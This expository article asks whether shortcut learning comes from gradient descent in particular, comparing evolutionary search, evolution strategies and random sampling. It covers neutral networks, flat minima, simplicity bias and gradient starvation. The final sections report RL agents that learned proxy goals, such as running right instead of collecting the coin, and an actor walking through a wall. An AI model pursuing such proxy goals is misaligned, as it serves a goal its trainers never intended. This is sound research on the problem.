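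None of this is guaranteed for every optimizer. Poisoned networks show that training can reach small, bad regions of parameter space when someone deliberately steers it there. Random sampling is still a useful baseline. If randomly sampled networks that fit the training data show a failure as often as SGD-trained ones do, the failure can be explained without SGD, even if an evolutionary search avoids it.

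Biology offers some evidence that searches without gradients can favor the solutions that random sampling produces most often. Mingard and colleagues cite work on the evolution of RNA's folded shapes, which predicts that evolution will reach a shape with a probability roughly proportional to how often random genetic sequences produce it. Natural RNA shapes show the same pattern. Mingard and colleagues consider this a better analogy for SGD than the usual one from physics, because it concerns which solutions a search reaches first and does not require the search to settle into equilibrium, although they say it needs further work.

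## How does evolutionary search choose among solutions that score equally well?

Selection can't separate candidates with the same score. If an evolutionary search still ends at some of them more often than others, the cause must be how it produces new candidates, how many it keeps and what happens to the ones that fail. Evolutionary methods differ in all of these, so some behave much like random sampling and others much like gradient descent.

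### Mutation among equally fit candidates

Biologists study this question using neutral networks, which are unrelated to neural networks. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same high fitness, in which two genotypes are linked if a single mutation can turn one into the other. Here, a genotype is a parameter setting, and the network contains the settings that fit the training data. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999) worked out where on such a network an evolving population tends to be.

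The simplest search follows a single lineage and tries one random mutation at each step. If the mutant fits the data, it replaces its parent, and otherwise the parent stays. Suppose mutation is symmetric, so that a step from A to B is as likely as the step back. If the lineage is equally likely to be at every fitting setting in its connected region, moves in each direction balance and the probabilities stay equal. In the long run it therefore visits all of these settings equally often, as Guess and Check would within that region. It cannot reach settings in a separate region. With real-valued weights, the search also needs a bound on their size, because otherwise the lineage keeps drifting outwards and never settles into a fixed distribution.

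A large population behaves differently because failed mutants leave no offspring and copies of other candidates take their places. Van Nimwegen and colleagues show that the share P_s of the population at node s settles where

ρP_s = Σ P_t,

where the sum runs over the fitting neighbours t of s, and ρ is the average number of fitting neighbours per candidate. In matrix terms, the shares form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix.

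In a chain of three fitting settings, A–B–C, A and C have equal shares of the population by symmetry. The equation for A gives ρP_A = P_B, and the one for B gives ρP_B = 2P_A. So ρ² = 2, and B's share is √2 times A's. About 29% of the population is at A, 41% at B and 29% at C, whereas the single lineage spends a third of its time at each. B has two fitting neighbours and the others have one, so more of B's mutants survive. A bad mutation removes a member from the population but only delays the single lineage.

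The same happens in longer chains. In the earlier example, a classifier separates a training point at −1 from another at +1, and any threshold between them fits. If mutations move the threshold in small steps, the fitting positions form a long chain. A single lineage spends half its time in the middle half of the interval, while a large population has about 71% of its candidates there. Gradient descent on the logistic loss settles exactly in the middle. On this problem, the population is therefore more concentrated near the middle than random samples would be, but less than gradient descent's solutions, even though all the fitting thresholds score equally well.

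The unit with 27 settings shows what this does to functions. Let a mutation change one parameter by one unit up or down, and count a step off the grid as a failure. With the first training set, which required output 0 on (0,0) and (1,0), solving the equation for the 15 fitting settings gives these shares:

| Function that fits | Single lineage | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 80% | 84% |
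| x₂ | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6.7% | 3.5% |

The population strengthens the bias towards the most common function. It also changes the shares of functions that have only one setting each. AND loses almost half its share because its setting has two neighbours that also fit, compared with three for each of the other two rare functions.

Whether a search behaves like a lineage or a population depends on the population size M times the probability μ that an offspring mutates. When Mμ is far below 1, almost all members at any given time are copies of the same candidate, so the population moves like a single lineage. Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this by simulating RNA molecules 18 letters long that had to fold into a target shape. The 51,028 sequences in their network had an average of 12.0 fitting neighbours each, and the equation predicted an average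 of 15.7 for a large population. The simulated average stayed near 12.0 when Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 when Mμ was about 500. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same two regimes to proteins.

The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues has about a thousand candidates, nearly all of them mutated, so its Mμ (population size times mutation rate) is near 1,000. That suggests it should favour robust settings, although its mutations shift every weight at once and its scores take many values. But the algorithm also carries over an unmodified copy of its best candidate, which can survive however fragile it is. If the user takes that copy as the result, it may be less robust than the rest of the population.

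The tendency towards robustness has exceptions. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved that a population ends up more robust than the average over its network if mutation is symmetric, every genotype off the network has zero fitness and the genotypes on it differ in robustness. Without symmetry, the population can end up less robust than that average, for instance when mutation is biased towards genotypes with few viable neighbours. The number of viable neighbours also doesn't fully determine how common a genotype becomes. In one of Altenberg's examples, 64 types form a line with a lethal type at one end. Sixty-two of the others have only viable neighbours, yet their frequency rises 20-fold with distance from the lethal type. No robustness evolves under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant bears no relation to its parent, and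 Guess and Check draws its candidates in this way.

### Solutions that arise first

These long-run shares matter only if the search continues after finding a good solution. If it stops there, the result is whichever solution arises first. A setting with many unfit neighbours is easier to reach from outside the network, so the first setting found tends to be slightly less robust than average. For the RNA network above, an approximate formula from van Nimwegen and colleagues gives 11.7 fitting neighbours for the first setting found, compared with the network average of 12.0. Stopping early can therefore bias the result in the opposite direction from continuing the search.

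A much larger effect comes from the encoding. Biology's counterpart of the parameter–function map is the genotype–phenotype map, which assigns to each genotype the trait or shape it produces. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, asked how long a population with phenotype q takes to discover phenotype p. When the population is large and varied, the median number of generations is about

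T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ),

where N is the population size, L the genome length, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the fraction of single mutations from q that produce p. If φ is a thousand times smaller, discovery takes a thousand times longer. For RNA shapes with 20 letters, the most frequent shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding every shape accessible from the same starting point would take more than 10¹³.

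Two shapes then competed in a population of 1,000. Single mutations from the starting shape produced the first 6.7% of the time and the second 0.15% of the time, and both were fitter than the starting shape. The first was much more likely to take over the population, even when the second was considerably fitter than the first, because the first arose earlier and more often. When two solutions score equally well, the rarer one has no fitness advantage to offset its later and less frequent appearance.

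A rare solution can lose because no candidate has reached it yet. This effect is separate from the preference for robustness, which appears in a population that has had time to settle. The two often favor the same solutions, since phenotypes produced by many genotypes also tend to survive mutation better.

The value of φ depends on where the search starts. In the RNA experiment, φ was roughly proportional to how common a shape was among all genotypes, but a single mutation from the starting region could not reach nearly a quarter of the shapes, including some common ones. A search that starts from a trained network may likewise depend more on which functions are nearby than on how much of the whole parameter space each one fills.

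Phenotypes that many genomes produce are often simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated genomes that encode square tiles with sticky edges, which assemble into larger shapes. The simulation gave the same maximal fitness to all of the roughly 13 million shapes made of 16 tiles. The 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. Many genomes produce symmetric shapes because these shapes reuse the same few sticky edges, which leaves the rest of the genome free to vary.

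How often a shape took over closely followed how often it came up in random sampling of genomes. Among equally fit shapes, evolution therefore added little to the preference that the encoding already had. Johnston and colleagues explain that preference with a general bound,

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces p, K(p) approximates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants of the map. A complex output must be rare under this bound, but a simple output need not be common.

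Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found the same preference in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from nine integers. In their simulations, frequent figures could also take over ahead of fitter, rarer ones. They also cite work on natural RNA that classifies molecules of 126 letters by coarse shape. All 68 shapes found in a database of functional RNA are among the 96 most frequent of about 10¹² possible shapes. Johnston and colleagues caution that the argument may fail for traits that depend on many genes, where variation can be more even in all directions.

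Evolutionary search and SGD may not share this bias when the evolutionary method uses its own encoding of the network. HyperNEAT, for example, evolves a compact description that generates a network's weights. If a shortcut appears when SGD trains the weights directly but not under HyperNEAT, the encoding could be responsible, because it changes which functions random variation tends to produce.

### How evolution strategies smooth the reward

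Evolution strategies keep no population from one update to the next. Their preference for robustness comes from their objective, the average reward in a cloud of perturbed settings around θ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write it as

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where F is the reward, ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ sets the size of the perturbations.

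The gradient of this average doesn't require the gradient of F. Write z = θ + σε for a perturbed setting. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−‖z − θ‖²/2σ²). Moving θ changes how likely each z is but leaves the reward F(z) alone. The derivative of the log density with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Averaging the reward times this derivative gives

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε)ε].

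The weighted sum of noise in the ES update estimates the right-hand side from a finite sample. Qiu and colleagues standardize the scores, which changes the length of the expected step but hardly changes its direction when there are many perturbations. Versions that replace the scores with their ranks no longer follow F_σ exactly.

To see what the smoothing favours, expand the reward around θ for small σ:

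F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient of F and H its matrix of second derivatives. The linear term averages to zero because ε is as likely to point one way as the other. In the quadratic term, the products of different components of ε also average to zero, while each squared component averages to 1. Only the diagonal of H remains, and its sum is the trace:

F_σ(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H.

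Curvature is negative at a peak, so smoothing lowers the peak, and it lowers sharp peaks more. For example, suppose two quadratic peaks both have height 1, but one has tr H = −100 and the other has tr H = −10,000. With σ = 0.01, the factor σ²/2 is 0.00005, so smoothing lowers the first peak by 0.005 to 0.995 and the second by 0.5 to 0.5. Gradient ascent on F climbs the unsmoothed peaks, which are equally high. Because the trace adds up the curvature over all parameters, a small average curvature can greatly lower a peak in a large model. In a network with a billion parameters, an average of −0.00001 per parameter gives a trace of −10,000.

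ES doesn't necessarily reach the peak with the higher smoothed reward. It climbs from where it starts, so if the two peaks are far apart relative to the perturbations, it may well climb the sharper one. ES favours flatter solutions more dependably when equally good solutions form a connected ridge. Suppose F = 1 − ½(1 + u²)v², so that every point with v = 0 has reward 1. Gradient ascent stops wherever it meets this ridge. On the ridge, tr H is −(1 + u²), so the smoothed reward rises gently towards u = 0, the flattest point, and ES drifts there. The large population at B in the three-node chain settled in a similar place for a similar reason.

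Lehman and colleagues built two-dimensional landscapes to show how σ affects where ES ends up. In one, the reward rises towards a peak whose centre is a small hole with zero reward. With σ = 0.16, ES placed the centre of its cloud in the hole, because most of the cloud then lay on the high ground around it. A user who kept only the central parameters would therefore have a solution with no reward. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the hole's edge, as ordinary gradient ascent did. In another landscape, a strip with zero reward separated the start from the high ground. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip, while low-noise ES and plain gradient ascent did not. Gradient ascent with enough momentum also crossed it, but it ran into the zero-reward area even when there was nothing on the other side, which high-noise ES avoided. Wide perturbations also kept ES from following a high-reward path to the end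 when the path narrowed.

Lehman and colleagues also found the preference for robustness in a realistic task, where a network with about 167,000 weights had to make a simulated humanoid walk. Random changes to the weights did much less damage to networks trained by ES than to similarly successful networks trained by a genetic algorithm or by TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The genetic algorithm used the same kind of mutation as ES but needed a much narrower spread than ES's σ = 0.02, so its networks only had to keep working under smaller changes. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the difference between keeping a population and averaging over a cloud of perturbed networks.

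### What remains as the mutations shrink

The smoothing term contains σ², so it disappears quickly as σ falls, leaving gradient ascent on the reward plus sampling noise. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured how closely ES matched SGD on MNIST. Their convolutional network had about 3.3 million weights, σ was 0.002, and each update used 10,000 perturbations. The reward was the negative of the usual classification loss, so ES and SGD had the same objective.

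The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged only 3.9%, compared with about 39% between the gradients of two random batches of 50 images. The low figure is unsurprising because 10,000 random directions span only 0.3% of the parameter space's dimensions. Yet after 2,000 updates ES reached 96.99% accuracy and SGD 98.69%. When Zhang and colleagues added enough random noise to SGD's gradients to lower their correlation with the true gradient to the same level, SGD's learning curve almost coincided with that of ES, including small fluctuations.

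That is good evidence that low-σ ES learns the way noisy SGD does. It doesn't show that the two end up with the same functions, and the experiment didn't test for shortcuts.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) gives a limit result for a different class of methods, which try random changes one at a time and greedily keep an improvement, without combining the scores of different changes. The paper defines this class to include the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues but exclude ES and genetic algorithms that recombine parents. The theorem applies to one batch of data and a smooth loss with a nonzero gradient. Under these conditions, the best sampled change converges in mean to the SGD step as the number of sampled changes goes to infinity and the allowed step shrinks to zero.

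No practical search samples enough changes to match the gradient closely. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that coming within 30 degrees of it is unrealistic beyond about 100 parameters. They argue that a search can still make progress because many directions are acceptable. Using 20 samples per step, they trained a network of 9,854 weights to over 60% accuracy on MNIST in 800 steps.

Even without a large sample, a single lineage also follows the gradient on average. Suppose it tries changes σε and keeps those that lower the loss. For small σ, the change in loss depends only on the component of ε along the gradient, which is a standard Gaussian number, so half the attempts succeed. Averaged over all attempts, the lineage moves downhill by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and its sideways movements average to zero. It therefore moves in the same average direction as gradient descent, but at a speed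 that doesn't depend on the slope's steepness.

At first, the sideways movement is larger than the downhill movement. In a network with d parameters, n attempts produce a random sideways displacement of about σ√(nd/2) and a downhill movement of about 0.4σn. The downhill movement becomes larger after about πd attempts, or about 31,000 for 10,000 parameters, provided the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. Smaller mutations need more attempts to cover the same distance, so more of their sideways movement cancels out.

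Kucharavy and colleagues found that the angles between successful random changes looked like those between any two random changes, and concluded that combining successful changes is probably undesirable. But when the loss is smooth and the steps are small, as their own theorem assumes, the sum of two changes that each lower the loss also lowers it. Averaging many such changes preserves the small downhill part they share and cancels most of the rest. Zhang and colleagues' network learned well with an averaged change whose correlation with the gradient was only 3.9%.

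The limits above concern the descent to a good solution. Once the gradient is zero, evolutionary search can still reach a different, equally good solution from gradient descent, even with very small mutations, if it runs long enough. A lineage needs a number of attempts proportional to 1/σ to travel a fixed distance down a slope, but about 1/σ² to wander the same distance across a plateau. With tiny mutations, it therefore reaches the plateau roughly where gradient descent would, and stopping the search there would show little difference between the two. If the search continues long enough, the lineage spreads over the whole connected plateau, while gradient descent stays where it arrived. A large population gathers in the robust parts of the plateau, where fewer mutations lower the score. ES moves along ridges of equal reward on a similarly slow timescale, because the slope that remains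 there is proportional to σ².

Gradient descent and evolutionary search also differ in the score they use, and small mutations don't remove this difference. Gradient descent needs a loss with a useful slope, so classifiers trained this way usually minimize the logistic loss, while an evolutionary search can use accuracy directly. In the threshold example, every position between the two training points has perfect accuracy. When mutations shift the threshold with σ = 0.5, the average accuracy under perturbation is 92.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 97.7% at 0, which gives ES a clear push toward the middle. With σ = 0.1, the difference is about one part in seven million, so ES gets almost no push, but gradient descent on the logistic loss still moves to the middle.

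If both methods used the logistic loss, evolution with small mutations should favor large margins, as gradient descent does. If SGD instead minimizes the logistic loss while ES maximizes accuracy, the comparison changes both the objective and the optimizer, and the limit results do not cover it.

### Whether robust settings compute different functions

ES can select more robust parameters without changing the learned function. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 gives exactly the same outputs. Noise of a fixed size then has a relatively small effect on the first layer and a much larger one on the second, so the original and rescaled weights can differ greatly in robustness.

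The reverse happens in the threshold example, where robust settings classify new points near the boundary differently from fragile ones. Ba and colleagues report a case that seems to mix the two. When ES fine-tuned language models, it changed the weights a lot overall, but a small set of the larger changes accounted for the improvement on the task. Most of the movement apparently had little effect on the score.

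SGD can also favor robust parameters. According to the flat minima hypothesis, the noise from small batches steers it towards solutions where changing the weights does little harm, and those solutions generalize better. Kucharavy and colleagues note evidence for and against this hypothesis and propose that flatness mainly reflects redundancy, meaning that a network detects the same features in several ways. They trained networks on eight of the ten digit classes in MNIST. The networks in flatter minima coped better with corrupted images but did not generalize better to the two missing classes. However, the researchers had produced the flatter minima with small batches and with dropout, which randomly removes signals during training, including parts of the input. Training on incomplete images could explain the resistance to corrupted ones, even if flatness contributed nothing.

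## Do shortcuts and unintended goals come from gradient descent in particular?

A network that relies on a shortcut computes a different function from one that doesn't, whatever the weights look like, so researchers can detect shortcuts by changing the inputs. They usually train the network on data where several features all predict the label, then test it on inputs where those features predict different labels.

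### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with features of known simplicity. In one, each input has 50 features, each a single number. The first feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples, so one threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one feature is enough for perfect accuracy. A second dataset has one five-band feature and 49 seven-band features. In the third, each input shows either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck.

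To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset. The feature keeps its usual range but no longer carries information about the label. They measured how well the network's scores separated the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result fell to about 0.5 when they randomized the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomized all the complex features at once.

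This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even when the data had 249 complex features and one simple one. On the stacked pictures, four standard image networks used only the digit. The networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy, and one of the image networks reached 95.4% on the cars and trucks alone.

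The networks relied on the simple feature even when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band feature could predict all of them. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of SGD settings and kept the best for each network. The networks still scored about 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was randomized.

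They describe this as a bias of SGD and its variants, but they tried only gradient-based optimizers. These were SGD, Adam and RMSProp, the last two of which rescale the step for each parameter. All three gave results between 0.495 and 0.502 when the simple feature was randomized, with each of four activation functions. The finding therefore doesn't depend on which of these methods one uses, but it could still depend on using a gradient, or it could come entirely from the networks.

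Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs contain a linear feature x₁, which equals the label y (1 or −1), a three-band feature x₂, and noise. For negative examples x₂ is 0, and for positive ones it is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the start of training, the noise largely determines which hidden units are active, so the first gradient depends mostly on how each feature correlates with the label. The average of y·x₁ is 1, while the average of y·x₂ is 0 because its positive and negative values cancel. Raising a weight on x₂ therefore helps half the positive examples and hurts the other half, so the weights on x₂ barely change while those on x₁ grow quickly. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly with a margin of at least 1. Once x₁ brings the examples to that margin,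 they no longer produce any gradient for learning x₂.

### How one feature starves another

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) argues that something similar happens with the logistic loss and is a leading cause of shortcut use. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

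A training example's margin, m, is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. An example counts for less in the gradient as its margin rises, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, where large scores almost halted SGD. Its weight is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4. If a network quickly learns one feature, the margins of all the examples with that feature rise. Those examples then contribute very little to the gradient, even if they contain other useful features that the network hasn't learned.

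Suppose every input has a strong feature equal to 3y and a weak one equal to y, and a linear model gives them weights w₁ and w₂. The margin is m = 3w₁ + w₂. Each step of gradient descent changes w₁ three times as much as w₂, so if both start at zero, the strong feature always supplies nine-tenths of the margin. At m = 4, it supplies 3.6 and the weak feature 0.4. If the strong feature then reverses sign, the margin becomes −3.2 and the model gets every example wrong.

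Training for longer doesn't help in practice. With very small steps, the weak feature alone would reach a margin of 4 after about 58 units of training time. When the strong feature is also present, the weak one contributes a margin of 4 only once the total margin reaches 40, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ units.

The formal definition of starvation isn't specific to gradient descent. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified setting, where the network is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters, the loss includes a penalty on large weights, and two features of unequal strength are coupled. It also happens in the linear model above. With a small penalty (0.005 times the sum of the squared weights), raising the first feature's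 strength from 1 to 3 lowers the response to the second from 1.96 to 0.52.

The penalized loss in this setting has only one minimum, so any method that reaches it, including evolutionary search, ends with the same function and the same starved feature. The choice of gradient descent matters more when training stops before the minimum, when there is no penalty, or when the network's loss has many minima.

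Evolutionary search can also produce a stronger form of starvation. If it scores candidates by training accuracy, a candidate that classifies everything correctly with one feature gains nothing from learning another. This starvation is stronger because accuracy gives correctly classified examples no weight, while the logistic loss still gives them a small one. A score that stops rewarding improvement can therefore cause starvation under either method. Gradient descent differs in that it consistently learns the fastest feature first.

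Pezeshki and colleagues tried to prevent starvation by penalizing large outputs instead of large weights, so that a strong feature could not keep driving the outputs up. Networks trained with and without this change both fitted 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The change raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on test images with small perturbations designed to mislead the networks. Changing the loss can therefore change which solution gradient descent finds among those that fit the training data, though this test measured robustness to these perturbations, not reliance on a known shortcut.

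Pezeshki and colleagues tested shortcuts with coloured digits, reversing the link between colour and label in the test set. Their new penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But colour matched the training labels 80% or 90% of the time, while label noise meant that the digits' shapes could predict at most 75%. Training accuracy was 91.1% for the ordinary network and 70.0% for the one trained with the penalty. The ordinary network had learned a better predictor of the training labels, so its reliance on colour doesn't show a preference between equally good solutions. They also note that the settings for all the methods in this comparison were chosen using the test conditions.

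### Whether shortcuts fill more of the parameter space

A shortcut might also be common simply because more parameter settings use it. To test this, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then showed them new combinations of these cues. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost every time, and a residual network also preferred it, but less strongly. On photographs of faces, networks tended to use ethnicity before gender and gender before age. These orderings were the same for all three architectures and varied little over ten random starting points.

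The preferred cues were also simpler. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by the size of the smallest residual network that could memorize its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

Scimeca and colleagues then looked for signs that solutions based on colour were more abundant. They trained networks on labels that only one cue could predict, so that each network relied on a known cue. They then perturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour still used it after large perturbations, while the others increasingly switched to colour as the perturbations grew. The researchers also connected a colour-based network to an orientation-based one by a path of weight settings that all fitted the ambiguous data. Networks along the path used colour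 until close to the orientation end.

This evidence is suggestive, but neither experiment measures volume. The retraining used gradient descent, so it shows where gradient descent goes from a given starting point, and gradient starvation could also affect where it goes. The path is only one curve through a space with a huge number of dimensions. Scimeca and colleagues also appeal to the theory that simple functions are common in parameter space, but the bound they cite has the same form as Johnston and colleagues' and doesn't guarantee that a particular simple function is common.

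Guess and Check could measure the volume more directly on a very small training set. With three classes, random guessing labels all 12 pictures correctly about once in 530,000 attempts, so finding random networks that fit should be feasible. Testing these networks on new combinations of cues would show how often they use colour when no optimizer is involved.

If we draw w₁ and w₂ in the linear model independently from the same Gaussian distribution and keep only the pairs that classify the training data correctly, 79.5% of the resulting models fail when the strong feature reverses. Most weight pairs that fit the training data therefore rely on the strong feature even without training, but gradient descent starting from zero raises the share to 100%.

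Gradient descent can also learn one feature faster than another when equal volumes of parameter settings rely on each. Suppose both features have the same strength, but the learning rate for w₁ is nine times that for w₂. Gradient descent then gets nine-tenths of the margin from the first feature and always fails when that feature reverses. Random sampling has no learning rate, so only half of its models fail. In the experiments on real networks, the simple feature may have been both faster to learn and used by more parameter settings, so the results don't show which of the two explains its success.

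One of Shah and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence on whether the linear feature wins only because networks learn it first. They began with networks that already used a seven-band feature, mixed their weights with random ones, and trained them on data that also contained the linear feature. If the first feature learned always kept networks from learning others, these networks should have continued to ignore the linear one. When at least half of the mixture was random, they ended up using the linear feature alone. Even with no random weights mixed in, they came to use it alongside the seven-band feature, which Shah and colleagues suggest may have happened because the starting network's training loss was not quite zero. The order of learning therefore had some effect, but the linear feature also had an advantage that didn't depend on being learned first.

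### Features that are already available

Some features are easy to extract from a network before any training. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Hermann and Lampinen with colour, shape and texture, in which training increased networks' reliance on useful features that were already partly decodable from their random weights. How easy a feature is to extract depends on the architecture and on how the inputs represent the feature. This should matter most to methods that make small changes to a starting network, including gradient descent and evolutionary search with small mutations, because they can use an easily extracted feature without changing the network much.

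In experiments on collages of digits and photographs, Teney and colleagues found that new activation functions changed how much networks relied on each half. They conclude that SGD does not inevitably produce a preference for simple features. However, they learned each activation function on validation images in which only the desired half predicted the label, so their method requires someone to know which feature is the right one.

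Even with the most favourable activation, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs were informative. Teney and colleagues attribute this gap to training dynamics. They didn't train any of the networks' weights by another method, so their results can't show whether those dynamics are specific to gradient descent.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

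In reinforcement learning, relying on the wrong feature can make an agent pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right, usually missing the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

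"Go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward when the coin is always on the right, so the training data can't determine which the agent should learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler, more favoured by the model's inductive biases, or rewarded more often than the intended goal. For example, they trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

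An agent may keep using a proxy that no longer works perfectly. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

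All of these agents learned by PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, with Adam as the optimizer. Yet the same optimizer could produce different proxies within one agent. A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward, and in these agents the two shared most of their network. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic predicted more reward on the near side. This difference may arise because the actor and the critic learn from different training signals.

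Langosco and colleagues also compare these failures with human evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. If the comparison holds, a search without gradients can also produce agents with proxy goals. But evolution selected genomes that build brains, which then learn during a person's life. This is quite different from evolving a network's weights directly.

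### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to prefer colour to shape, as the networks in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments did.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents. They found that the original game shrinks the picture before the agent receives it, which makes the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels.

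Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that detects its goal mainly in the red channel will see a yellow gem but not a green line, while an agent that uses the green channel will see both and may then choose by shape. Given a red line and a green line on a plain black background, about as many agents preferred red as green, although many had no strong preference.

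Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour comes largely from an arbitrary choice of channel. But the strength of an agent's preference for green over red accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. They also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel was informative, and expected them to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

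Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Comparing one gradient-trained agent with one evolved agent would reveal little about the methods, because two agents trained by the same method can differ just as much in their preferences.

### What evolving the same network should show

The linear model with one strong and one weak feature gives a rough idea of what to expect from different methods. The table shows what share of the models that fit the training data fail when the strong feature reverses. The figures for the evolutionary searches assume small mutations, a limit on weight size and scoring by training accuracy.

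| Method | Share that fails |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 79.5% |
| Single lineage, after a long search | 79.5% |
| Large population, after a long search | 90% |
| Evolution strategies starting from zero, on average | 100% |
| Gradient descent starting from zero | 100% |

Models in the large population rely on the strong feature more often than randomly sampled models do, because mutations more easily break models that use the weak one. Evolution strategies behave like gradient descent here because the slope of the smoothed accuracy is also three times as large for the strong feature as for the weak one.

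Real networks may behave differently, but the explanations still lead to different predictions about them. If shortcuts are common because they fill more of the parameter space, evolved networks and random networks that fit the training data should use them about as often as SGD-trained networks do. Searches with large populations and evolution strategies with wide noise might use them even more, because they tend to favour flat regions, and Scimeca and colleagues found that the loss was flatter around colour-based networks than around orientation-based ones. However, they judged flatness from plots along random directions, which can mislead when networks have weights of different sizes.

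If the order in which gradient descent learns features is the main cause, random networks that fit the training data should use the shortcut less often. Evolved networks selected for accuracy should vary more from run to run, because the search keeps whichever sufficient feature it finds first, though some would probably still use the shortcut. Evolution strategies with very small noise should give nearly the same result as SGD when they use the same loss and starting weights, since they follow the same gradient.

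If the main cause is that some features are already available, the starting point and mutation size should matter most. A search with small mutations should favour the shortcut much as gradient descent does. One with large mutations depends less on where it starts, so it should behave more like random sampling.

None of these explanations predicts that the shortcut would disappear completely when someone evolves the same network on the same data. If it did disappear, it would be worth checking whether a difference in the encoding, the score or the amount of search might be the cause before concluding that gradient descent is especially prone to learning shortcuts.

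The same applies to goals. When the coin is always on the right, evolution cannot distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that goes right, because both receive full reward. Adding a few levels with random coins might help evolution less than it helped PPO. If a genetic algorithm scores each candidate on ten levels and 2% of levels have a random coin, 82% of candidates never encounter one. Evolved agents might then misgeneralize more often, but only because they were scored on too few levels.

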